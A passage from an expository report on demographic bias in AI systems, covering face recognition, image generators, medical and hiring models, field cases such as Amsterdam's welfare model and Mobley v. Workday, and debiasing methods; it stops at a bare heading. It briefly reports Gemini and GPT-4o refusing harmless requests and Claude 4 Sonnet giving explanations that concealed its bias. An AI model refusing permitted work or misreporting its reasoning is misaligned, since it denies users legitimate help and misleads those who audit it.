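| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

Press reports quoted the row for a threshold of 0.80, where the false positive rate for black people is more than 100 times the rate for white people. That ratio is unreliable, because 0.04% of the roughly 1,600 searches for white people is probably a single false positive. At 0.70 the ratio is about four, but half of all searches for black people who were not in the database returned a match. In the invented example above, lowering the threshold also shrinks the ratio and harms far more people.

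At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm produces no false positives, but the share of people it correctly finds differs by race. It finds 97.9% of Asian people who are in the database, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of black people. In a criminal investigation, a miss usually benefits the person in the photograph, so this gap mostly affects victims and the police.

Unequal false positives affect people already in the database, who may become suspects, rather than the unknown person in the search photograph. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would be returned by mistake if the people being searched for had the same demographic profile as people arrested. White men made up about 69% of those arrests but 29% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men made up 7% of arrests and 27% of false top matches. The estimate assumed equal numbers of each group in the database,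 so the real imbalance may be smaller.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that UK police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The software was also out of date. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached 5.9 by the time of the test, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

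The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, in a news story that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Whether a difference is statistically significant depends partly on the size of the test. At a threshold of 0.85, the old algorithm had a false positive rate of 1.2% for black women and 0.0% for white people, but the laboratory judged the variation between groups too small to be statistically significant with 401 volunteers.

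### Scarce examples and poor photographs

The two kinds of error have different main causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false non-matches depend heavily on photography. Too little light hides detail in dark skin, too much washes out detail in fair skin, and a camera fixed at one height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Better lighting and cameras would reduce the gap in false non-matches between groups without changing the algorithm.

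False match rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs. NIST suggests that a group's scarcity in the training data can cause this. A system trained on few photographs of West African women may rely on features that most of them share, and so mistake one for another. Photographs collected from the web do underrepresent some groups. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early dataset of captioned Yahoo news photographs, 77.5% of the images showed men. Some Chinese algorithms do well on East Asian faces, which also fits NIST's explanation.

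Scarcity is only part of the cause. The Federation of American Scientists cites experiments in which models trained on balanced data were still unequally accurate for men and women or between races. One dataset had equal numbers of images from four racial groups, but showed Asian and Indian faces at a larger size than the others. Very poor images can also create false matches. Grother shows an example in which photographs of two different people received a high similarity score when one was only 32 by 24 pixels.

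None of these causes involves a stereotype. A system that confuses two West African women has learned too little about their faces, while a language model that calls every nurse "she" has learned an association from many examples. Training on more varied photographs is a sensible remedy for the first problem but may do little for the second.

### Counting the people in generated images

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions. To audit one, researchers give it a prompt that doesn't specify a sex or race, such as "a photo of a doctor", and classify the people in the results by their apparent sex or skin tone. They compare each group's share of the images with its share of the real occupation. Appearance is an imperfect guide to identity, and most audits use only two sex categories, male and female.

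The first audits of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, found a strong skew. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, which showed that neutral prompts about jobs and character traits produced images that exaggerated existing gender and racial disparities. Explicitly asking for the opposite of the stereotype had limited effect. The review also describes a test by Wang and colleagues in which the model associated lighter skin with pleasant things.

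*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared images from four generations of Stable Diffusion with American labour statistics for 20 occupations. Women make up 48% of scientists in the statistics but 1% to 18% of scientists in the images, depending on the version.

| Version | Average shortfall of women, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 27.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 31.2 |
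| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 20.4 |

The title fits the first three versions better than the last, which has the smallest gap. The gap is also much smaller when the images are compared with a narrower category in the labour statistics. Women made up 8% to 20% of the cleaners in the images, compared with 46% of workers in the main category and 29% of those in the narrower one, for janitors.

Commercial models differ more from one another. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 models on 75 prompts about people at work between 7 July and 1 August 2025. Another AI model judged whether each picture showed a man, and agreed with a human rater on 135 of 140 sample images.

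| Occupations | Men in images | Men in US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Typically male | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| Not typical of either sex | 68.3% | 49.8% |
| Typically female | 22.5% | 17.0% |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes. The first row supports this, but the last doesn't, because the images contain slightly more men in typically female jobs than the workforce does. If the models only exaggerated stereotypes, they would show fewer men in those jobs. A general tendency to show men explains all three rows better. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports a similar result. Its average shortfall of women is larger in the occupations it classes as female-coded than across all 20 occupations.

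The share of men ranged from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3, with Google's Imagen 4 at 52.0% and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 at 66.7%. Each model produced at most 75 pictures, so its figure has a margin of error of about 11 points and the exact ranking means little. An even total could also result from opposite stereotypes in different jobs, though Contreras reports that the best model weakened the stereotypes as well. Contreras's company sells the testing tool, so the case for more testing should be treated with caution. But the differences between models are too large to be chance, so their makers evidently have some control over who appears in response to a neutral prompt.

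These comparisons measure the images against the workforce, but pictures on the web already differ from the workforce, as the research on women's ages online found. The comparisons therefore can't show whether a model exaggerates the patterns in its training data or reproduces them accurately.

### Does the model exaggerate its data?

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could compare a model with its data directly, since Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on a public collection. They examined version 1.4, which learned from 2.3 billion images with English captions, and measured amplification for each of 62 occupations as

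A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. If 25% of the engineers in the training images are women and the model generates 10%, then A is 40 − 25, or 15 points. The average over four prompts was 12.57 points, which looks like substantial amplification.

Much of that excess came from a difference in wording between the training captions and the prompts. Web captions often state a person's sex when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions did so for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The prompts never stated it, so comparing the images generated from "mechanic" with all training pictures of mechanics includes many pictures whose captions are unlike the prompt. Among training pictures of engineers, 40% of those whose captions mentioned sex showed women, compared with 10% of the rest.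 The model's images of engineers also showed women 10% of the time, so they did not amplify the bias in the pictures whose captions matched the prompt more closely.

| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that don't mention sex | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
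| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |

The wording around a job title affects which kind of job it refers to, as well as the sex of the people shown. Training captions with the word "president" included some about the heads of Planned Parenthood and of a local business association, while the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" mostly produced national leaders. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, bias amplification was minimal.

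About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared when the captions and prompts were comparable. This changes the explanation for the skew, but the images are still skewed. People type short prompts, and someone who asks for an engineer still gets a smaller share of women than the training pictures contain. The model has learned from caption writers, who call a male mechanic simply "a mechanic". Adding pictures of women to the data might not help unless some of their captions also said just "a mechanic" instead of "female mechanic".

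### Google's overcorrection

Google's Gemini chatbot made the opposite error in February 2024. When asked for a German soldier of 1943, it generated people of several races in uniform, including black and Asian soldiers. It also generated racially varied Founding Fathers and popes. Google suspended the generation of images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature, and began restoring it in late August with a new model.

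Prabhakar Raghavan, then a Google senior vice-president, explained the failure the next day in a company blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

A request for "a nurse" leaves the person's race open, so variety is a reasonable default, but a request about the German army in 1943 largely determines the race of the people shown. Google's correction didn't distinguish well enough between these cases, so it overrode accurate historical information along with stereotypes. The episode is a poor example of bias inherited from public data, since the error came from a deliberate correction. It shows that developers can change who appears in generated images,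 and that applying the same demographic target to every prompt is a bad way to do it.

### Models that interpret images

Some models combine the two problems because they must recognise what is in a picture and then describe it in words. Medical models are the most serious example. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on chest X-rays and the reports written about them. Across five collections of X-rays, the models missed disease in women and black patients more often than radiologists did, and missed it most often in black women. For some conditions, such as an enlarged heart, one model, CheXzero, missed the disease in about half of the black women who had it.

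A missed diagnosis is a false negative, so scarce training data and thresholds matter here as they do for faces. To isolate the effect of scarcity, Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) varied the share of women in X-ray training sets and found that accuracy fell for whichever sex was underrepresented. But Yang and colleagues also found that their models' internal representations contained a good deal of information about patients' race and sex, which could let a model use those traits as shortcuts. The images came from hospitals rather than the open web, so avoiding scraped data would not by itself prevent the problem.

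Stereotypes are easier to identify when a model answers in words. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang et al., 2025, *Nature*) describes FHIBE, a set of photographs that Sony AI researchers used to test BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 that answers questions about pictures. When they asked what the people did for a living, the model sometimes called them sex workers, drug dealers or thieves, and did so more often for some ancestries and pronouns than for others. Nothing in the photographs supported these answers, so neither a threshold nor a blurred picture can account for them. The model had learned the associations, though a 2023 model is weak evidence about current assistants.

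In another task using the same photographs, some systems were less accurate for people who used the pronouns "she/her". The researchers traced part of the difference to a more innocent cause, the greater variety of these people's hairstyles.

### Photographs taken with consent

FHIBE contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony obtained their informed consent, paid them and let them withdraw their images later. Participants stated their own ancestry, pronouns and age, so researchers don't have to guess these from faces, as they do with scraped photographs.

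FHIBE shows that developers can test vision models for bias without scraping the web. Training takes far more data. Stable Diffusion was trained on more than 200,000 times as many images as FHIBE contains, and nobody has shown that a company could collect billions of photographs with consent. Many uses need far fewer, though, and a developer could combine a large general collection with a smaller consented one chosen to fill its gaps. The consented collection would help most where the training data includes too few people from some group. It would help less with stereotypes, because photographs taken with consent can still have captions such as "female mechanic."

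## Observation of systems in use

Tests with invented CVs or volunteers' photographs measure what a system does with cases that researchers chose. How often people lose a job or a benefit as a result of the same behaviour also depends on what an organisation uses the system for and who acts on its output. Few studies have examined these outcomes for language models. Resnik's literature search found hardly any systematic studies of harm outside the laboratory, and in June 2026 Gao and colleagues still called the evidence on discrimination by language models in hiring "thin".

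*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are rapidly entering emergency call handling, although their fairness there is "largely untested". The study itself is another laboratory test, covering 11 models. A person's religious appearance affected the models' decisions most, followed by gender and race. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin than in English, and racial bias was stronger in English, so a test in one language does not reliably predict bias in a service that takes calls in another.

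The amount of bias also depends on the task. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were biased against traditionally privileged groups when they had to answer yes or no, but showed very little bias in their summaries. An office that uses a model to summarise files may therefore see much less bias than the study found in the yes-or-no answers.

In a later field experiment, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed all the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and fewer of them reported gender discrimination. The results are encouraging for AI interviewing, but they don't show how the AI would have ranked the applicants.

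Most well-documented cases of bias in use involve older kinds of program, which learned from an organisation's own records instead of the web. These cases show how bias arises in practice but are weak evidence about training on public data.

### The same question from William and Jessica

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, is the closest thing to a field study of a chatbot. It tested whether ChatGPT's answers change with the user's name, which ChatGPT often has because its memory feature stores facts from earlier conversations. The researchers took real user requests, covering 66 tasks such as writing a CV or a story, and generated answers to the same request under names that suggested men or women and four racial or ethnic groups. To avoid having people read private conversations, the researchers had another model compare the answers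 and judge whether any difference reflected a harmful stereotype.

The quality of the answers did not vary with the user's name. Harmful stereotypes appeared in about one answer in 1,000 on average, and in about one in 100 for some tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. When a user asked that model for five simple projects for "ECE", it suggested projects in early childhood education to Jessica and in electrical and computer engineering to William. Each answer looks reasonable alone, so Jessica, who never sees William's, would have no reason to complain of bias. User complaints are therefore a poor way to detect the problem.

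The study also found that post-training reduced these stereotypes, but Wang, Shen and Thaler found that in hiring it enlarged the differences between groups. This may be because raters readily notice a stereotype in a story but can't see a small difference between two applicants' scores.

The results have several limits. OpenAI studied its own product, and outsiders can repeat the method on public chat collections but not on the private ones. The model that judged the answers agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender, but less often about race. The study covers only English conversations and models released by 2024. A rate of one in 1,000 is low for any one user, but it would mean 1,000 harmful stereotypes across a million such answers.

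### A health program that predicted cost

The best-known field study of algorithmic bias predates chatbots. American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and easier appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is based on the scores that one such algorithm gave to 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, along with their medical records.

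The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients therefore generally had to be sicker than white patients to be considered automatically.

The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, and it did this about equally well for both groups. But at the same level of illness, black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had worse access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and next year one will receive $9,000 of treatment and the other $7,200. A perfect predictor of cost would rank the first patient higher, although both need the same help.

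The researchers estimated that removing the gap in health at the cut-off would raise the share of black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. In a national data set of about 3.7 million patients, this version reduced the number of extra chronic illnesses among black patients above the cut-off, a measure of excess untreated need, by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

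The bias came from the choice to predict cost. Adding more patients to the data would have made the predictions more accurate without making the selection fairer. A matched-pair audit would have missed the problem, since changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. The researchers found it only because they could compare the scores with the patients' actual health.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

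In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, in a scandal that involved a risk-profiling algorithm and brought down the cabinet in 2021.

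Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias. It also gave Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, the model's code and later the test results by group. Lighthouse Reports analysed the model with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

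The results for the first version depended on the measure of fairness:

| First version of the model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

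The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. ProPublica and Northpointe's dispute over COMPAS involved the same kind of conflict between measures. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data were labelled as needing investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. City staff assigned those labels and may have judged the groups differently, so the base rates could be biased.

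Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city's caseworkers had the reverse bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

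To correct the model, the city reweighted the past applications used to train it. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse for the other applications. The model never saw nationality, so the reweighting presumably worked by weakening the influence of facts correlated with it. On past applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

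In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, this time with real consequences. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold set too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed the overflagging, but Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation for the reversed bias.

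Chance may have contributed to the gap between men and women. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men (an invented figure) and 18.3% of the women, which is 22% more. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in 13. A longer pilot would have helped settle this, and the project's manager wanted another 12 months. But he could not rule out that the model discriminated, and in November 2023 the alderman for social affairs stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

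The city went back to the caseworkers after stopping the pilot, so the bias did not end. The pilot shows that a correction can pass a test on earlier applications and still fail on later ones, but it does not show that a fair model is impossible. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, now marks the model as out of use but still states that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That description does not reflect what happened in the pilot.

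Some of the people affected also objected to running an algorithm on every applicant, a concern that equal error rates would not have addressed. In 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates told the city that this was disproportionate and that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case about AI in hiring is a lawsuit against Workday, whose recruitment software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports his claim that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and that employers rejected him every time, sometimes within hours. His CV names Morehouse College, a historically black college, which could reveal his race.

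The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, and that the AI therefore learns to favor similar people. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess only qualifications and employers make the decisions. Even if the allegation is true, the bias would come from company records, not public data.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but she has allowed claims of "disparate impact", which concern practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. In 2024 she let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, though not an employment agency. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains the distinction. On 16 May 2025 she let applicants over 40 join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 people have joined.

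On 6 March 2026, Lin held that federal age discrimination law lets job applicants as well as employees bring disparate-impact claims (HR Dive, 2026). On 22 June she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she then refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the age ruling. On 14 September the plaintiffs asked her to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability.

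None of these rulings found that the software discriminates. In the May 2025 order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the plaintiffs must eventually prove a significant disparity between groups and a specific practice that caused it. At the first stage, they only had to plausibly allege that the applicants had enough in common, and doing so only allowed the court to notify other people who might want to join the case.

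Workday's filings of 10 November 2026 dispute the evidence for causation. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's argument that, for the great majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

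Workday's best argument is that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If the features caused the rejections, results should differ between the two groups. But the plaintiffs joined the lawsuit because employers had rejected them almost everywhere, so their accounts could hardly show a difference. A fair comparison would need the success rates of all applicants, by age, with the features on and off.

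Mobley's 100 rejections can't settle the matter either. According to a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through the system in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had that average chance independently, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be about 1 in 2,700, so if a million people each sent 100 applications, about 370 of them would be rejected every time by chance. The number would be much higher if some people apply mostly for jobs that attract many candidates, which is likely.

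### What New York's bias audits reveal

New York City has tried to make employers publish the missing data on how automated hiring tools treat different groups. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use these tools to screen candidates to have an independent auditor check them every year and to post a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates in the same way as the four-fifths rule.

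For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. The published audits are therefore not a representative sample, and we could infer little from them about hiring software in general, even if their ratios were excellent.

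The ratios are also hard to interpret. Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a disparity at one of them. A ratio of 0.75 could reflect a biased tool or a difference in the applicants' qualifications, and a ratio of 1 could conceal a tool that marks down better-qualified applicants from one group. The law requires no minimum ratio. It also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit would not address the age claim against Workday.

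The law has so far produced more evidence about compliance than about bias. Enforcement has been weak, although fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, whereas the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

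### Why field evidence is scarce

Much of the necessary data is private. In the Workday case, Judge Lin had to order the company to produce a list of customers that had enabled its AI features, after a dispute over which products counted (HR Dive). Even a willing organisation may be unable to share its records. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse Reports individual cases, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Job applicants often don't know that software assessed them, which may be one reason there are few lawsuits.

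Researchers also rarely see what would have happened if a different decision had been made. An employer learns how well its new staff perform but not how well the people it rejected would have done. In Amsterdam's first test, staff re-examined the applications that the model had flagged, but this could not reveal mistakes in applications that nobody examined. Accounts of the live pilot disagree about whether caseworkers still screened every application alongside the model, which would have been necessary to compare the two.

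People also usually review the software's output before a final decision is made. In Amsterdam, one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third decided on the benefit. The final decisions alone therefore wouldn't show whether the model was biased, since staff might have corrected its bias or added their own. Wilson and colleagues' experiment on screening CVs showed that a model's bias can still do harm when a person is involved.

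Laboratory tests remain better at isolating a cause, because the researcher can change a name and nothing else. Field data can reveal errors that such a test excludes, such as a badly chosen target or a correction that stops working when the applicants change. An employer could combine the two methods by having the software score every application but showing recruiters the scores for only a random half of its vacancies. Comparing each group's interview rates between the two halves would measure how the software changes recruiters' decisions, including any bias it adds or removes.

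## Attempts to remove bias, and what they show about whether it is inherent

Amsterdam's corrected welfare model passed its fairness test on past applications but failed on new ones. Corrections to language models can fail in the same way. A method is therefore evidence against reading (b), that no known method removes bias, only if it also works on new tasks and leaves the model useful.

### Changing the training text

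Developers can delete harmful text before training. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies described in them. The filters reduced harmful content but left vulnerable groups more underrepresented, perhaps because pages about often-abused groups contain many of the words that trigger the filters. Filtering also had inconsistent effects on stereotype scores in the earlier comparison of data mixtures.

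Another approach is to add or substitute counterfactual examples, such as changing "the engineer said he" to "the engineer said she". *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) applied this to a text collection in which 28% of gendered words were female. Simple swapping changed 190,000 sentences, but a human checker approved only 40 of 100 sampled decisions. A stricter version, in which a language model checked grammar and context, changed 80,000 sentences and got 77 of 100 right. It brought the female share to within 8 percentage points of 50%. For religion, the stricter version changed only about 1,200 sentences, because writers seldom mention a religion unless the sentence is about it.

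The researchers then trained three small models further on the swapped text. They also trained a control on similar text without the swaps, which many earlier studies had left out. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the paper's balance scores converted into percentages:

| Measure | Original model | Control | Swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs score (50% means no preference) | 64.1% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
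| Male words, in sentences about typically male jobs | 79% | 80% | 53% |
| Female words, in sentences about typically female jobs | 71% | 60% | 74% |
| Accuracy at choosing sensible continuations | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.6% |

The CrowS-Pairs score improved after training with the swaps, but it improved more in the control, which had ordinary further training, so the swaps don't explain the improvement. The swaps did have a large effect on how the model treated typically male jobs. They also made it more likely than the control to treat nurses and other typically female workers as female, probably because the method mostly replaced male words with female ones. The model seems to have learned to write "she" more often rather than to treat sex and occupation as unrelated. Swapping in both directions might work better. Accuracy fell by more than five points, but this was due to the further training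 rather than the swaps, since the control had a similar loss.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) reports reducing gender bias without harming language modelling, by having a large model write richer context around each gender swap.

### Further training

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. They applied these to three models by putting worked examples in the prompt, training the models on instructions, or guiding them in revising their own answers. Revision, alone or combined with training, ranked above eleven existing methods. In the best result, average bias fell to 2% and accuracy on reasoning tests was 90%.

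The improvement partly carried over to kinds of bias that the method had not targeted, where bias fell by at most 14.8%. Revision did well even without training, so much of the benefit may come from having a model check its answer. This check requires extra computation each time and doesn't change what the model has learned.

### Asking the model to be fair

Most users of commercial models can't retrain them, but they can add an instruction to the prompt. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, April 2026) tested this with models acting as hiring managers. The study grew out of a 2024 thesis, so its seven models are old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model saw 120 real CVs under different names or pronouns and answered separate questions about the candidate's qualifications, whether to hire and what to pay. Overall, the models were 14% more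 likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, yet most offered women slightly less money, with an overall pay gap of under 3 cents on the dollar.

The researchers then asked the models for reasons, added a line about upholding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly, or did both. Neither change reliably reduced bias. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

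The diversity line often seems to have widened the hiring gap. When only names indicated sex, the p-value for the difference between men and women fell in five of six models. For GPT-3.5 it fell from 0.012 to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ with the same number of CVs, which suggests a much larger gap. This change barely shows in the paper's bias measure, which is 1 minus the p-value and so rises only from 0.988 to almost exactly 1. A model may have treated the mention of diversity as a request to favour women.

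A plain instruction to ignore gender is a fairer test. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested one on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format. CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher than those with men's names on a ten-point scale without the instruction, and 0.14 points higher with it. The change was not significant, though the study tested only one wording.

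Instructions reduce some kinds of bias. Americans saw less political slant in models' answers when researchers told the models to be neutral. A model can perhaps detect that an essay is one-sided while writing it, but a slight preference for women shows up only across many applicants.

### Why anti-bias prompts had looked effective

Earlier hiring tests had found that anti-bias prompts worked. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) first reproduced that result. The study used 111 real CVs from information technology workers, with the names and pronouns changed, and tried four anti-bias instructions. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them. In four open-weight models, the average racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage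 points.

They then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page, as an employer might. With the same instructions, all four models now favoured black candidates, by up to 12 points on average. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured them by 6 to 9 points. The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, and the same preferences appeared for a job at Palantir in Texas. Asking the commercial models to reason first mostly removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

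Karvonen and Marks attribute this to unpredictable interactions between parts of the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the two models with the largest gaps may have had the preference all along and shown it only when they had to reject many people. In the simple test, the open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, which left little room for a gap. The two models whose acceptance rates later fell furthest, to 54% and 40%, showed the largest gaps. If this explanation is right, the instructions had not removed the preference even in the simple test, and an audit needs to make a model about as selective as the employer will be.

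The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic details changed, and none of its reasoning mentioned race or gender. It recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because her military computing skills would transfer to a private company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly because his experience was mostly military.

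### Withholding names

An employer can delete the name instead of asking the model to ignore it. When Hoffstedde and colleagues did this with an automatic filter, nearly all of the gap between men and women disappeared. This was inevitable because the name was the only difference between the two versions. Their more useful finding was that GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder had replaced the name, apparently because of its safety filter.

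Real CVs contain clues besides names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 nameless CVs for jobs in Singapore and tested 18 models. The models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from languages, and could usually infer gender from pastimes such as baking or building computers. Chinese and white men generally did best, and Malay and Indian women tended to do worst. The average gap between the best and worst groups was 6 to 7 percentage points. Some of these clues, such as membership of a robotics club, may be relevant to a job. But when the CVs differed only in the stated language, all four models given that test still chose the Chinese-associated version most often.

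A model can recognise someone's background without penalising them for it. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) varied a few lines about community life and interests in 620 Australian CVs while keeping the stated language the same. Nine models identified the intended background 76% of the time, yet any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates' scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. Forcing the models to choose between two CVs produced a selection ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination, but the gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie. The shortlisting test in Singapore counted only candidates with the top score for each job, so tiny differences could decide the result, which may explain part of the disagreement.

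Wording can also affect the salaries that models estimate. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 CVs, and the models' salary estimates were 1% to 3% higher on average for the male versions. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. Removing such words from real CVs is hard and may not be enough. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that after names and gendered wording were removed from machine-written German CVs, gender was still easy to infer, but ethnicity was not.

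Deleting every clue to an applicant's sex would also delete evidence of their qualifications. For example, a line about leading a women's engineering society suggests the applicant's sex but also describes leadership experience.

### Removing race and gender directions inside the model

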